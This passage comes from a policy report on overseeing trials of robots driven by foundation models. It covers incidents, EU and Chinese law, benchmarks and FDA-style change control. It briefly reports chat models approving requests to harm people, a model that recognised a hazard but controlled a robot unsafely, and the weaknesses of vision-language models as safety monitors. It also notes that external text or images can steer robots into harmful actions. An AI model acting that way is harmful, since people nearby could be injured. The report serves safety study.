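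Public registers cover some related fields. In 2021, NHTSA ordered manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems, and it has published the data. That order would cover a death like Herzberg's, including one during a test. The FDA publishes reports of harm from medical devices, mostly devices already on the market, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission runs a public database of complaints about consumer products. The AI Incident Database, a private project that includes the Tempe crash, relies heavily on news coverage, so it misses events that are not known outside a company.

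None of these registers requires a US company to publish near misses from robot tests in its own building. Such a requirement would need careful definitions. California makes companies that test automated cars report how often the software hands back control or the operator takes over. NTSB notes criticism that this gives companies a reason to let the software keep driving in doubtful situations. A robot company that had to publish every emergency stop might likewise discourage staff from pressing the button. Requiring reports of unexpected contact or uncontrolled movement would be less likely to have this effect, especially if the company also had to report how many hours its robots ran near people.

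### Whether product tests should count as research on people

One argument for treating company tests as research on people is that a robot arm swinging at someone's face is equally dangerous whether the team hopes to publish a paper or ship a product. Yet an ethics committee may review only the plan of the team that hopes to publish. Medical-device law already avoids part of this problem, since a company that pays for its own trial of a walking robot still needs a committee's approval.

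Companies can reply that other laws already protect the people involved. Employers must provide a safe workplace, regulators can act against dangerous products, and an injured bystander can sue. Ethics committees may also know too little about robots to judge a test, and a committee that meets monthly could not keep up with a team that changes its software every day.

This reply is fairly convincing for employees. Most gaps in their protection concern enforcement and reporting, which an ethics committee would not fix. Consent would not add much either, because an employee whose job depends on testing the robot is not entirely free to refuse. A tested emergency stop, a near-miss log and a safety engineer whom the chief executive cannot easily overrule would probably protect them more than a consent form.

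The reply is much weaker for bystanders. Workplace law did not require anyone to review the danger to Herzberg before the test. Product law did not prevent Uber from switching off the Volvo's automatic braking, because federal standards did not require cars to have it. A lawsuit could compensate her family only after her death.

Extending the Common Rule to Uber might not have protected her. The rule's approval criteria concern risks to research subjects, and she was not one. Uber also could not have asked everyone who might cross a road in Tempe for consent. The review that the investigators recommended to Arizona fits this problem better, because it would have required Uber to explain to experts, before the car went out, what would stop the car if the software failed while the operator was looking at her phone.

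## Trials of robots run by foundation models

Uber's engineers at least knew that their software would drive a car along a road, whereas a household robot that runs on a foundation model has no single job. Its owner can ask it in ordinary words to clear the table or pass the scissors, and it will probably try, even if its engineers never tested that request in a similar room.

### From a camera image to a movement

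Many of these robots use a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written or spoken instruction into motor commands. For example, if a volunteer says "pass me the blue cup" to a robot arm that hands objects to people, the model uses the request and the camera images to produce the commands that move the arm.

1. The cameras take a picture. Software divides it into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. It does the same with the words of the instruction and adds the current angles of the arm's joints.
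2. A large network combines all these numbers. Its engineers first trained it on pictures and text, much of it from the internet, so it can usually connect the words "blue cup" with the right patches.
3. Another part of the network turns the result into motor commands. It learned to do this from recordings of robots at work, often with people steering them. It usually produces a batch of commands at once, for example 50 that cover the next second.
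4. The arm carries out some or all of the batch, the cameras take a new picture, and the cycle repeats until the task ends or somebody stops it.

The software accepts any sentence as input, and the network normally produces some movement in response, whether or not its training included anything similar. The software never checks a request such as "pass a cup" against a list of permitted tasks.

The network may also be unable to rank instructions by who gave them. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) notes that these models generally lack the ranking that chat assistants use to put a developer's rules above a user's requests. If a homeowner has closed a room to the robot and a guest asks it to fetch something from there, the network may give both instructions equal weight.

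Sending commands in batches affects safety because the robot may be acting on an old image. If the arm finishes a one-second batch before it uses a new image, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second can come 1.6 metres closer before the network reacts. Engineers can shorten this delay by replacing the rest of a batch partway through. Tsai and colleagues warn that sending commands more often is not enough, because the relevant delay runs from the change in the room to the change in the robot's motion. An ethics committee should ask for that delay in seconds. If the model is responsible for slowing the robot near people, the formula for the minimum separation distance should include the delay.

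### Risk assessment without a fixed task

A risk assessment normally starts from a known task. For the original handover study, the engineers could list the cups and tools, work out how the arm would carry each one and look for ways it could hurt somebody. But if a room contains 30 movable objects, and a volunteer can ask the robot to do ten things with each of them in any of five places, there are 1,500 possible tasks. At ten minutes per task, the assessment would take 250 hours, and it would still consider each object in isolation.

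Moving one object can affect another. In an example from Tsai and colleagues, someone asks a robot to move a desk lamp whose cord has caught around the handle of a glass pitcher near the edge of the table. The robot has handled lamps and glassware before. It plans a path on which its arm touches only the lamp, but the cord drags the pitcher to the floor. An engineer who had assessed "move the lamp" and "move the pitcher" separately could have approved both.

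Cameras do not capture some of the facts that matter for safety. A robot needs a glass's position and shape to pick it up and hand it over, but it may also need the temperature to do so safely, and a hot glass can look just like a cold one.

Tsai and colleagues suggest starting from the harm instead of the task. A research team would name an outcome to prevent, such as spilling a hot drink on someone, and then ask whether the protection still works when a chair blocks the way, the floor is slippery or a new request arrives while the robot is holding the cup. This is more practical for a committee, since there are far fewer ways to injure a person than things a person might ask for. It also allows for what they call safe noncompletion, where the robot fails to deliver the drink but puts it down somewhere harmless.

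The robot still has to recognise the danger. In one set of experiments that Tsai and colleagues cite, a safety filter restricted a robot arm differently depending on whether it held a dry sponge or a cup of water, and stopped it from putting a metal cup in a microwave. Another set consisted of 30 trials with a four-legged robot that worked out from its camera images where it should not go. The remaining failures occurred because the software misinterpreted the scene or put the boundary in the wrong place, so better enforcement of the boundary would not have prevented them.

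How quickly a robot can stop safely depends on its task. In one test, a fixed arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds when its software did not account for the liquid, but the water tilted by 22.3 degrees and spilled. When the software accounted for the liquid, the arm took 0.87 seconds to stop and the water tilted by only 5.3 degrees. If the arm starts at 1 metre per second and a person is walking towards it, the extra 0.14 seconds adds about 29 centimetres to the separation distance required by the formula. If the drink is hot, a team that measured the stopping distance with an empty cup would not have left enough space to avoid both hitting the person and scalding them.

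External text or images can also cause a robot run by a foundation model to take harmful actions, so an assessment that considers only honest requests is incomplete.

Tsai and colleagues report no experiments, and nobody has yet shown that a robot can keep track of all these dangers in an ordinary home. They accept that a team may instead restrict where and how the robot works. That is probably the better choice for a first trial with volunteers. The team could remove knives and hot drinks and let the robot accept only a few requests, but it would then learn less about how the robot would behave in a real kitchen.

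### Trials in homes

Companies have already taken these robots into homes. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the π0 and π0.5 models as particularly relevant to household use because their developers intended them for messy, real surroundings such as kitchens and bedrooms. Physical Intelligence, the San Francisco company that developed the models, tested π0.5 in 2025 in three homes that had not appeared in the training data. A robot with two arms on a wheeled base put dishes in the sink and tidied bedrooms, and the company scored how much of each task the robot finished.

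Such a score is a reasonable measure of skill, but a robot that gets full marks in an empty kitchen could still swing a plate into someone who walked in. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* describes the same mismatch between success on a benchmark and safety in a home. It also notes that dropping something heavy or pushing too hard during a handover is more serious when the other person is a child, is elderly or has limited mobility.

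Later in 2025, Physical Intelligence described a successor, π*0.6, that learned from its own work. The robot attempted a task, and a human operator could take over to correct its mistakes. The engineers then retrained the model on its successes, its failures and the corrections. The robots made espresso, assembled boxes and folded laundry, including in homes. On some of the hardest tasks, this training more than doubled how much work the robot completed in a given time and roughly halved its failure rate.

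Each round of retraining gave the robot a different controller. The lower failure rate is little evidence that the robot became safer, because a failure here means an unfinished task, not an injury. The higher output may even mean that the robot became more dangerous. Making fewer mistakes would raise output without adding danger, but if the robot gets more done by moving faster, it also hits harder.

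The Common Rule generally does not cover company tests like these, even when they take place in someone's home. The closest academic comparison is the Cornell team's home feeding trial, in which participants could change the robot's settings through a language model. A review board approved that trial, and the team published a log of interventions.

The company 1X used human operators more openly. In October 2025 it began taking orders for NEO, a humanoid for the home, and told buyers its staff could remotely steer the robot through tasks it had not yet learned. When Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal* tried NEO that month, a 1X employee wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled it in every task she saw. 1X said owners would have to approve such sessions and could choose to blur people in the video and put rooms off limits.

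An owner who accepts these terms has agreed to something like a trial, although no ethics committee needs to have read the terms. The owner's children and visitors are bystanders who have not agreed, yet the robot could hit them and a stranger may be watching them through its cameras. If a university team ran the same trial and analysed that footage, a visitor could well count as a research subject.

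None of these accounts describes an injury, but none of the teams set out to count injuries either.

### Remote operators and rescues

A remote operator can help a robot finish a difficult job but is poor protection against a sudden movement. If the video takes 0.2 seconds to reach the operator, who needs 0.5 seconds to react, and the command takes 0.1 seconds to get back, an arm moving at half a metre per second travels 40 centimetres before the command arrives. An operator in another city also cannot pull a robot off a person, and can do nothing if the internet connection fails. Somebody in the room therefore still needs a hardwired stop button.

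Operators also make trial results harder to interpret. Tsai and colleagues recommend that researchers report any outside intervention as a rescue, not as prevention by the robot. If the handover arm swings towards a volunteer's face and its own software stops it, that counts as prevention, but if the student presses the stop button, it counts as a rescue. Nobody is hurt in either case, so an injury log would not show the difference.

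The distinction between injuries and rescues matters most when a team plans to remove the supervisor. Suppose a robot completes 200 handovers without injuring anyone, but staff stop it six times. The injury rate is zero, and the rescue rate is 3%. If the next trial takes place without staff in the room, the rescue rate is the more useful forecast of injuries. It is probably too high, since careful staff stop a robot before they are sure that it will hit anyone. The team could find out how many of the six movements would have hit the volunteer by replaying them with a dummy in the volunteer's chair.

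Counted this way, the University of Washington's feeding trial had at least two rescues. A software shutdown stopped the robot after the emergency button failed, and Jonathan Ko pressed the button himself at the next meal. Before the researchers leave participants alone with the robot, they should show that it can prevent the same movement by itself.

In a trial with a remote operator, the team also needs to record who is in control at each moment. If a person steered the robot for nine hours out of ten and nobody was hurt, the team has only one hour of evidence about the model. The record would also help the team tell whether the model or the operator caused an injury, which matters to both the injured person's lawyer and the engineers. The team may need to train the operator or slow the robot down after an operator's mistake, but a mistake by the model may recur in every home that has the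 same version.

### Safety benchmarks

Researchers can test a model's judgment without putting anyone near a robot. The best-known tests are probably Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks. The first version, from 2025, uses scenarios based on real scenes and hospital injury reports, and checks whether a model's judgments about what a robot should do match people's. The best combination of a model and a written set of rules matched people's judgments in about 84% of cases. The benchmark concentrates on difficult cases that seldom come up in a household, so this result does not mean a robot would do something dangerous one time in six. A second version, released later that year, adds videos in which a safe situation becomes dangerous, and tests whether models detect the danger and when they would step in.

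*LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Hundt et al., 2025) tested chat models on written requests for robots. Every model approved at least one request that could seriously harm someone, and the approved requests included taking away a person's mobility aid. No robot carried out the requests. The models were already old when the paper appeared in a journal, and newer ones may well refuse more of these requests.

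A model that refuses dangerous requests in conversation may still act unsafely when it controls a robot. *Look Before You Jump In* (November 2026) gives an example in which GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's newest models, recognised a household risk but did not behave safely when it controlled a robot. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* cites similar results from an earlier benchmark, in which software agents noticed hazards but failed to make safe plans. A transcript of a model explaining why hot pans are dangerous therefore gives an ethics committee very little evidence of what the robot arm will do with one.

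The benchmark in *Look Before You Jump In* has 91 hazardous scenes in six categories, based on housing and product-safety standards and on surveys of home insurance. The researchers sorted the scenes by how clearly the instruction reveals the hazard and tested whether changing the wording made a difference. They also included 12 harmless scenes. Without these, a model that refused every request, or was too clumsy to carry any out, would look perfectly safe. Twelve is a small number, since one needless refusal changes the score by eight percentage points.

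A failure of this kind could occur, for example, because the network doesn't register a hand in front of the gripper, or because it registers the hand but loses that information before it outputs a movement. *Beyond Behaviour* (2026) tries to distinguish these cases by examining the numbers inside three vision-language-action models at the stages that handle vision, language and action. The researchers used 306 videos of household scenes, graded by how severe the harm would be, and 1,200 five-second videos of robot arms. The arm videos cover six kinds of hazard, two of which are hands and people, with 200 clips of each kind.

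Unlike a list of failed tasks, this method could show engineers which part of a model to repair. But in this part of the study, the models received one still frame at a time, with the same instruction to "complete the household task" and no feedback from their own movements. A still frame does not show whether a hand is reaching towards the gripper or pulling away from it. Video generators also made all the clips, so no real hand was in danger, but it is uncertain whether the models would respond the same way to a real person.

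The household videos come from *HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether a vision-language model can watch a robot and detect an unsafe action in time. The paper reports that existing models have serious weaknesses as monitors and proposes a two-level system that better balances speed and accuracy. Speed deserves as much attention as accuracy because a monitor that needs two seconds to identify every danger correctly cannot stop an arm that reaches a volunteer's face in one second.

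Tests with physical robots also have limits. Tsai and colleagues caution that force, temperature or spilled water in a safety test is not direct evidence of human injury. A committee can reasonably turn down a trial because of a poor benchmark score, but a good score is a much weaker reason to approve one because it does not show how fast the arm moves or how hard it can press.

### Children kicked by performing robots

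In the most widely seen injury by a humanoid in 2026, a robot performing martial arts at an amusement park show kicked a boy in the abdomen. This happened on 1 June in the botanical garden in Urumqi, in the Chinese region of Xinjiang, and NBC News shared the video a week later. *You have to see this! Child kicked by robot at amusement park* (Johnson, 2026) describes the robot moving to music with children and adults standing around it. It threw a few punches, turned and raised its leg into the boy, who doubled over. The robot then stepped back and stood still, and no adult appeared to go to the boy straight away.

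The boy was not seriously hurt, and his parents went to the police, according to *China robot attack on a boy mid-show* (2026) by the Hong Kong broadcaster TVB News. The Indian broadcaster NDTV quotes a *Shanghai Daily* report that his mother complained about how slowly the staff reacted.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* lists the exact cause of the kick as not established and identifies the robot as probably a G1, made by the Chinese company Unitree. RT en Español's *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026) reports that the parents said staff were operating the robot, but RT is a Russian state outlet and the other reports do not confirm the claim. Many people who shared the video thought the robot had attacked the child of its own accord, which the evidence does not support.

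The punch-and-kick sequence was set to music, so it looks like a stored routine that somebody started by remote control, though this is a guess. If so, the robot would have kicked whatever stood in that spot, and the mistake was starting the routine with a child there. If an operator was choosing each move, the mistake was one of aim or timing. If the robot was choosing its own moves, its designers have a much harder problem. These reports don't indicate that the robot ran on a foundation model, so the kick is not evidence about how safe such models are.

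The boy was within reach of the kick, whoever or whatever chose it. China Newsweek's Chinese-language article *Five-Year-Old Girl Loses Four Teeth* (2026) reports that the show had no rigid barrier and that many children were watching from close by. It describes a similar case in Chengdu in February 2026, at a performance that also had no physical barrier. A humanoid about 1.6 metres tall left its preset path, moved towards the crowd and knocked over an elderly spectator, who was bruised.

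The manager of another Chinese amusement park, whom China Newsweek calls by a pseudonym, said that anyone who can afford a robot can go into this business, since operating one by remote control takes little experience. His park has four trained operators. It bans large, fast movements while a robot interacts with children, and staff clear people away before any big move. He said that such precautions depend entirely on each operator's discipline.

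The case that most resembles a research trial is that of the girl in the article's title. On 12 November 2025, a robot kicked her in the face while she was visiting a science museum in Xiangyang, in central China, with her kindergarten. She lost four teeth and needed three stitches. The company that runs the museum's exhibits said the robot was a Unitree. The museum attributed the injury to human error, saying the operator had misjudged the safe distance and operated the robot wrongly.

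Yangcheng Evening News (2026) reports in *Unitree Robot Kicks Out Girl's Teeth*, also in Chinese, that staff were still adjusting and rehearsing the robot's act at the time and had not yet opened it to the public. A museum official said the operator was still in training. The girl was therefore a bystander at a test held where a kindergarten class could walk up to it. Rehearsing in a closed room would have protected her whatever software the robot ran on.

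The museum opened its humanoid robot exhibit to the public on 12 December 2025, one month after the kick. Her family asked several times for the operator's qualifications and training records, but nobody had produced any by late August 2026. The exhibit company then settled with the family for an undisclosed sum, and local officials said her parents were satisfied.

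## European and Chinese rules on research with learning machines

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, allows exhibitors to demonstrate a robot that does not yet comply with safety law, provided that they display a visible sign stating this and that people nearby are adequately protected. The regulation applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive that has no provisions on machines that learn. China's main rules govern the research project rather than the machine.

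### Self-evolving behaviour

A manufacturer must assess a machine's risks before selling it or putting it into service. If the machine has what the regulation calls "self-evolving behaviour", the assessment must also cover later hazards that are foreseeable at the outset as part of the machine's intended evolution. For example, if the handover arm is meant to learn quicker movements from each week's recordings, its engineers must assess the quickest movements they expect it to learn as well as the cautious ones it starts with. They don't have to assess hazards that nobody could foresee, so people may dispute after an injury whether the hazard was foreseeable.

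The regulation does not define "self-evolving". A robot arm that adjusts its own parameters while it works clearly qualifies, and a frozen controller probably does not. It is less clear whether the term covers a controller that engineers retrain on a server and then reinstall, because they could argue that they changed the robot and it did not evolve by itself. A careful team would assume that the term applies, since the person in front of the robot faces the same new behaviour whoever made the change.

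The control system of a self-evolving machine has to meet three extra requirements:

- It must keep the machine within its "defined task and movement space".
- People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.
- Software that performs a safety function must record data on its safety decisions, and the records must last for a year.

Engineers can define the movement space with a fence or a programmed boundary, but a foundation-model robot that accepts any request may not have a defined task in any useful sense.

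Another rule, which covers all machines, bars both the machine and its operators from changing its settings or rules, even during a learning phase, if the change could create a hazardous situation. Read literally, this forbids overnight retraining unless the team can show that no resulting controller would be dangerous. An independent safety layer is probably the most practical way to comply, because retraining cannot alter its limits.

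The machine must also collect evidence of any change to its installed software or configuration. This requirement is broader than the checksum in ISO 10218, which covers only safety settings. It would give an ethics committee a record of when the controller changed. However, the wording refers to software installed on the machine, so it may not cover a model that runs on a remote server.

The regulation even tells designers to avoid monitoring that requires lengthy concentration, which was the job Uber gave its operator in Tempe.

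### Outside assessment and substantial modification

Most manufacturers may assess their own machines. Six categories of product need assessment by a notified body, an outside organisation officially designated to check products. They include safety components with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to ensure a safety function. If such a system is built into a machine, the notified body assesses only that system.

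The European rules favour teams that keep safety separate from learning. If a neural network in the handover arm detects people, slows the arm as they approach and keeps learning, a notified body must assess the network. If the network only decides how to reach for a cup, and a conventional scanner slows the arm, no outsider has to examine the network. The manufacturer can assess the scanner without a notified body if it follows the official European standards for such devices.

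A later change can require a new assessment if it is a "substantial modification". A change qualifies only if the manufacturer neither foresaw nor planned it and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. It must also require either new protective devices that involve changing the machine's safety control system, or extra measures to ensure the machine's stability or strength. Anyone who makes such a change in a professional capacity takes on the manufacturer's duties.

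A weekly update that the manufacturer planned is therefore never a substantial modification, however much it changes the robot's movements. The original risk assessment has to cover it. An unplanned update may not be a substantial modification either. For example, if a new controller swings the arm faster but the existing speed limit still makes contact safe, the update doesn't count as substantial because the robot needs no new protective device. If the robot needs a scanner connected to its safety controls, the modification is substantial even if the team never installs one, because the definition depends on what the risk requires.

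### The laboratory exclusion

The Machinery Regulation does not apply to machinery "specially designed and constructed for research purposes for temporary use in laboratories". A handover arm built for one experiment and dismantled afterwards fits this description. The exclusion depends on the machine's purpose and location, not on who is in the room. The regulation therefore protects neither a volunteer in the laboratory nor the engineer who built the arm. Both must rely on other rules, such as ethics review for the volunteer and workplace law for the engineer.

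The exclusion does not cover a prototype in a volunteer's home, because a home is not a laboratory in the ordinary sense. A furnished test flat on a university campus might count as a laboratory, but the regulation does not define the term.

Even without the exclusion, the regulation applies only if somebody supplies the machine commercially or puts it into service. A company that lends prototypes to families free of charge may well be supplying them commercially, since the definition does not require payment. A university is less likely to be, but anyone who builds a machine and puts it into service for their own use also counts as a manufacturer. "Putting into service" means the first use of the machine for its intended purpose, and a university could argue that a prototype on trial has not reached that stage. The argument would be weak if the robot had already done its intended job, such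 as bringing a volunteer breakfast, every day for a month.

The home robot could also fall outside the regulation, which excludes household appliances intended for domestic use if they come under EU law on low-voltage or radio equipment. A robot vacuum cleaner is one example, and the maker of a tidying robot with an arm could claim the same status. The tidying robot would still have to meet the safety requirements of those laws, but they let manufacturers assess health and safety themselves, so a heavy arm could get a lighter check for use in a family kitchen than in a factory.

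It is also unclear whether the laboratory exclusion applies when a team buys a commercial arm and gives it a new learned controller. The arm's maker designed it for general sale, so the arm itself is not research machinery. The university could argue that it built something new by combining the arm with a gripper, cameras and software for one experiment. That is plausible if the team has rebuilt much of the equipment. The argument is weaker if the team has only loaded a new controller, because the regulation's definition of machinery already includes an assembly that lacks only its application software. The new controller would then be a modification of an existing machine, and the team would have to check whether the modification was substantial.

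### The AI Act's rules on research and testing

Article 2 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, exempts AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. It also exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market, except testing in real-world conditions. A university can therefore test a controller built solely for research in people's homes without coming under the Act, but a company testing a future product there cannot rely on either exemption.

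Article 60 sets conditions for real-world tests of systems the Act classes as high-risk, and Article 61 covers consent:

- The developer must submit a testing plan to a national authority and obtain approval. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, that counts as approval in countries whose law allows it.
- The people taking part must give informed consent, and the developer must document it and give them a copy.
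- They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason or suffering any disadvantage, and can ask for their personal data to be deleted.
- The test may last six months, with a possible extension of another six.
- The developer must report serious incidents to the authority and deal with the danger immediately, or else suspend or end the test.

Article 61 requires the developer to tell people about the "possible inconvenience" of taking part, a term that understates an injury such as losing four teeth. The Act's general definition of informed consent is better, because it requires information on every aspect relevant to a person's decision.

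Bystanders get only part of this protection. The definitions reprinted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60a* describe a subject as someone who participates in the test, so the developer does not need a visitor's consent. But serious harm to anyone's health counts as a serious incident, so if the robot broke a visitor's arm, the developer would have to report it, normally within 15 days.

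Articles 60 and 61 of the AI Act do not apply directly to robots regulated as machinery. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery to a list of products exempt from most of the Act, to avoid overlapping rules. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by the German occupational-safety body KAN, the change was proposed at short notice and remained contentious for a long time.

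The same amendment added Article 60a, which lets each member state decide whether to allow real-world tests of high-risk AI in machinery under the Act. A country that does so must adopt a framework that includes a testing plan agreed with an authority and most of Article 60's conditions, among them consent, withdrawal, the time limit and incident reporting. The framework need not require registration in the EU database. It also need not require that people can reverse or disregard the system's decisions, although such a requirement could not undo a blow from a robot arm.

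Even then, many learned controllers would fall outside the framework. An AI system in a machine is high-risk only if it is either a safety component or the machine itself, and the law also requires an outside assessment. Under the July amendment, a system whose failure would endanger people is a safety component, so the network that moves the handover arm probably counts as one. But if a conventional scanner performs the safety function, the Machinery Regulation does not require an outside assessment. On this reading, a company could test the arm in homes without a testing plan or consent under the AI Act, even though the arm could still hit someone.

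The European Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. These requirements must reflect a list of AI Act provisions that includes incident reporting but not Article 60 or Article 61. However, the July amendment extended Article 60 to high-risk AI in medical devices, so it could apply to a learning exoskeleton regulated as a medical device, alongside the rules for device trials.

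### China's ethics-review measures

In September 2023, China's Ministry of Science and Technology and nine other bodies issued trial measures on the ethics review of science and technology, which took effect that December. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published an English translation, *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025). The measures cover any research or development that involves people as participants, whoever funds it. They also cover projects that do not directly involve people but may endanger life or health, so a test that could injure only bystanders may need review. The US Common Rule would generally not cover such a test, or one that a company funded itself.

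Companies, universities, research institutes and medical institutions must set up an ethics committee if they work in fields such as life sciences, medicine or AI and their research touches on "sensitive" ethical areas, which the measures do not define. Other organisations may set one up if they need it. An organisation without a committee must ask a qualified outside committee in writing to review its project.

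A committee needs at least seven members, including people with relevant technical expertise, specialists in fields such as ethics and law, and people from outside the organisation. The US rule is less strict and does not require any member to know about robots. For a robot trial, the committee must check the consent form, the emergency plan and the arrangements for treating or compensating injured participants. It also checks whether algorithms are reliable and controllable. It normally has 30 days to decide, and approval requires the votes of two-thirds of the members present.

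Some projects need a second review by outside experts. The ministry lists seven categories of such projects. One is the development of highly autonomous decision systems for settings with safety or health risks. A learned controller that selects a robot's movements near people seems to fit, although the measures set no threshold for "highly autonomous". Another category covers systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect a person's behaviour, emotions or health. An exoskeleton that adjusts its own settings as its wearer walks might qualify.

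The committee reviews a listed project first. The organisation then asks a local or sector authority to convene at least five experts, none from that committee. Two-thirds of the experts must agree, normally within another 30 days, before the committee makes its final decision. If the state already requires official approval that covers ethics, the project may skip this second review.

Project leaders must promptly report changes that may alter the risk, and the committee can let the project continue, suspend it or review it again. Two committee members can approve a small change through a simplified procedure if it does not affect the balance of risks and benefits. For listed projects, follow-up reviews must take place at least every six months, and a major change in risk also requires a new expert review.

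### The 2026 measures and enforcement

In April 2026, ten government bodies issued further trial measures specifically for AI. According to MLex's *China rolls out first comprehensive AI ethics framework with review rules* (2026), the measures require companies, universities, research institutes and healthcare providers to set up ethics compliance systems for AI research and development. *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, lists controllability and trustworthiness among the matters reviewers should focus on. These would be useful criteria for a robot whose behaviour changes, if committees turned them into tests.

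The measures built on the 2023 system. An earlier draft, translated in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, allowed organisations to outsource their ethics committees. Digital Watch's *China AI ethics draft translated by Georgetown’s CSET* reports that the draft required follow-up every 12 months, or every six months for projects that needed expert review, as in the 2023 measures.

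There is little public evidence of enforcement. *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026), another Xinhua report, describes a programme announced in May 2026 that begins in provincial-level regions with national AI pilot zones. The programme is meant to explore how ethics review can work in practice, which suggests that many procedures are still being developed. The report's examples of growing risks include algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence, but not injuries from robots.

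The 2023 measures prohibit starting a project without approval, exceeding the approved scope and obtaining approval by deception. They set no fines of their own but refer to penalties in other laws. The organisation that ran the project is the first to investigate a violation, unless it or its head is under suspicion, so a robot company might have to investigate its own engineers after an unapproved test.

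The measures were in force when the robot kicked the girl in Xiangyang. But staff there were rehearsing a show, and it is doubtful whether that counts as research or development.

### Weekly updates in ten homes

Suppose a company puts a one-armed wheeled robot in each of ten homes for 26 weeks, starting in February 2027. The robots fetch objects and hand them to people. Every week, the company retrains the controller on recordings from all ten homes and installs the new version. A conventional scanner and a fixed speed limit form an independent safety layer. For the table, suppose also that the robot is not a medical device and that the European authorities do not treat it as a household appliance.

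| | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The company normally assesses the robot itself | An ethics committee and probably a panel of outside experts must approve the project |
| Consent | The Machinery Regulation does not require it, though national ethics rules may | Required, and the committee checks the form and procedure |
| Weekly updates | The first risk assessment must cover foreseeable changes, and the robot must record changes to its installed software | The company must report changes that may alter the risk |
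| Injuries | The company must correct a robot that breaks the rules and immediately tell the authorities if it is dangerous | The company needs an approved plan for treatment or compensation |
| Later checks | Authorities can demand technical documents | Follow-up reviews at least every six months |

If a network that detected people and kept learning replaced the scanner, the European company would need a notified body to assess the network. The network would also count as high-risk under the AI Act once the rules for AI in products apply in August 2028. If the member state had adopted a testing framework, the company would have to agree on a testing plan with an authority and obtain consent. The trial could then run for its full 26 weeks, but a year-long trial would need an extension.

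If a university ran the trial purely for research, the AI Act would not apply, and the university's ethics committee would probably do most of the checking beforehand. In China, the university would go through the same two reviews as the company.

The weekly updates are a problem for both systems. A Chinese committee and expert panel could take two months to review the project, so they could not review every version. The Chinese company would probably describe the weekly retraining in its original application. It could then argue that an ordinary update was part of the approved plan and needed no report. The European company could argue much the same, because a planned update is not a substantial modification. By the first compulsory follow-up in China, up to 26 versions could have run in the homes.

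An increase in risk would still have legal consequences in both Europe and China. If the version installed in week 12 began reaching past people's faces, the Chinese company would have to report it, and the European company could no longer rely on a risk assessment that had not considered such movements. But somebody would first have to notice the change, and neither system expressly requires the company to test each new version on a dummy before installing it in the ten homes.

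## Proposals for overseeing trials of foundation-model robots

An ethics committee could insist on a dummy test before every update even where no law requires one. Suppose a university wants to try a kitchen robot in the homes of 20 people aged 75 and over. The robot has one arm on a wheeled base. It runs on a foundation model, and an independent safety layer limits its speed and force. It fetches food, pours drinks and wipes surfaces on request. Each home has five one-hour sessions a week for four weeks, with a staff member in the room. Every weekend the team retrains the model on that week's recordings for use the following week.

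The participants would go through 400 sessions, 100 with each of four versions of the controller. Regulators, surgeons and robotics researchers have proposed ways to oversee a technology that changes while people are using it. Most were writing about medical devices or operations, so their proposals apply to a kitchen robot only by analogy.

### Approving updates in advance

A US company that sells a medical device containing AI can ask the FDA to approve certain future updates together with the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes the plan the company has to submit, which consists of a description of the intended changes, a protocol for testing and installing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025.

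An ethics committee could ask for the same three parts in the kitchen trial and approve them along with the study. This would borrow from medicine only by analogy, because the robot is probably not a medical device and the FDA authorises these plans when a company applies to sell a product, not when a team starts a trial.

The FDA recommends that the plan contain a few specific changes, each of which the company can test. "Retrain the grasping of cups and bowls on new recordings, without raising any speed or force limit" might qualify, but "improve the robot every week" would not. The plan should also state how often the company will send updates and whether every device will get the same one. If the team tuned the model separately for each home, it would have 20 versions a week with five sessions each, and would learn very little about the safety of any of them.

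Changes that give a device a new use generally fall outside the plan. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a company retrains software that detects when a hospital patient becomes unstable and finds that the new version can also predict instability. The company has to apply again before offering the prediction. A kitchen robot retrained on pouring might likewise turn out to be able to slice bread. The software company can choose not to advertise the new function, but a trial participant can ask the robot to slice bread even if nobody has advertised that ability. The team therefore needs software outside the model that allows only requests on a permitted list.

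The FDA wants each new version compared with both the original and the most recent one. The comparison with the original matters because small changes add up. If the team allowed each of its three updates to push 5% harder than the version before, the last one could push 16% harder than the robot the committee approved. The company must not install a version that misses a preset threshold. It may repeat the test only if it traces the failure to something outside the plan, which for the robot could be a broken camera.

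A dummy makes large samples possible. The team could seat one with force sensors at a kitchen table and put each new version through 300 handovers and pours. At five minutes each, these would take 25 hours, which could just fit into a weekend, or about half that with two robots. If no run exceeds the force limit, the true rate of exceeding it under those conditions is probably below 1%, by the 3/*n* rule. However, the dummy won't reproduce how a person might reach for a cup too early or change their mind unless somebody moves it that way.

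Robotics researchers have made similar proposals specifically for robots. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of models and learning methods, argues that release tests should run the updated controller together with its monitor, filter and fallback, because an update can disrupt how they work together. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) recommends recording which safety checks the team ran on which versions of each component. When a component changes, every check that depended on it counts as out of date. If the kitchen team fitted a new gripper in week three, this record would show that the team had to repeat the force measurements, even if the model was the same.

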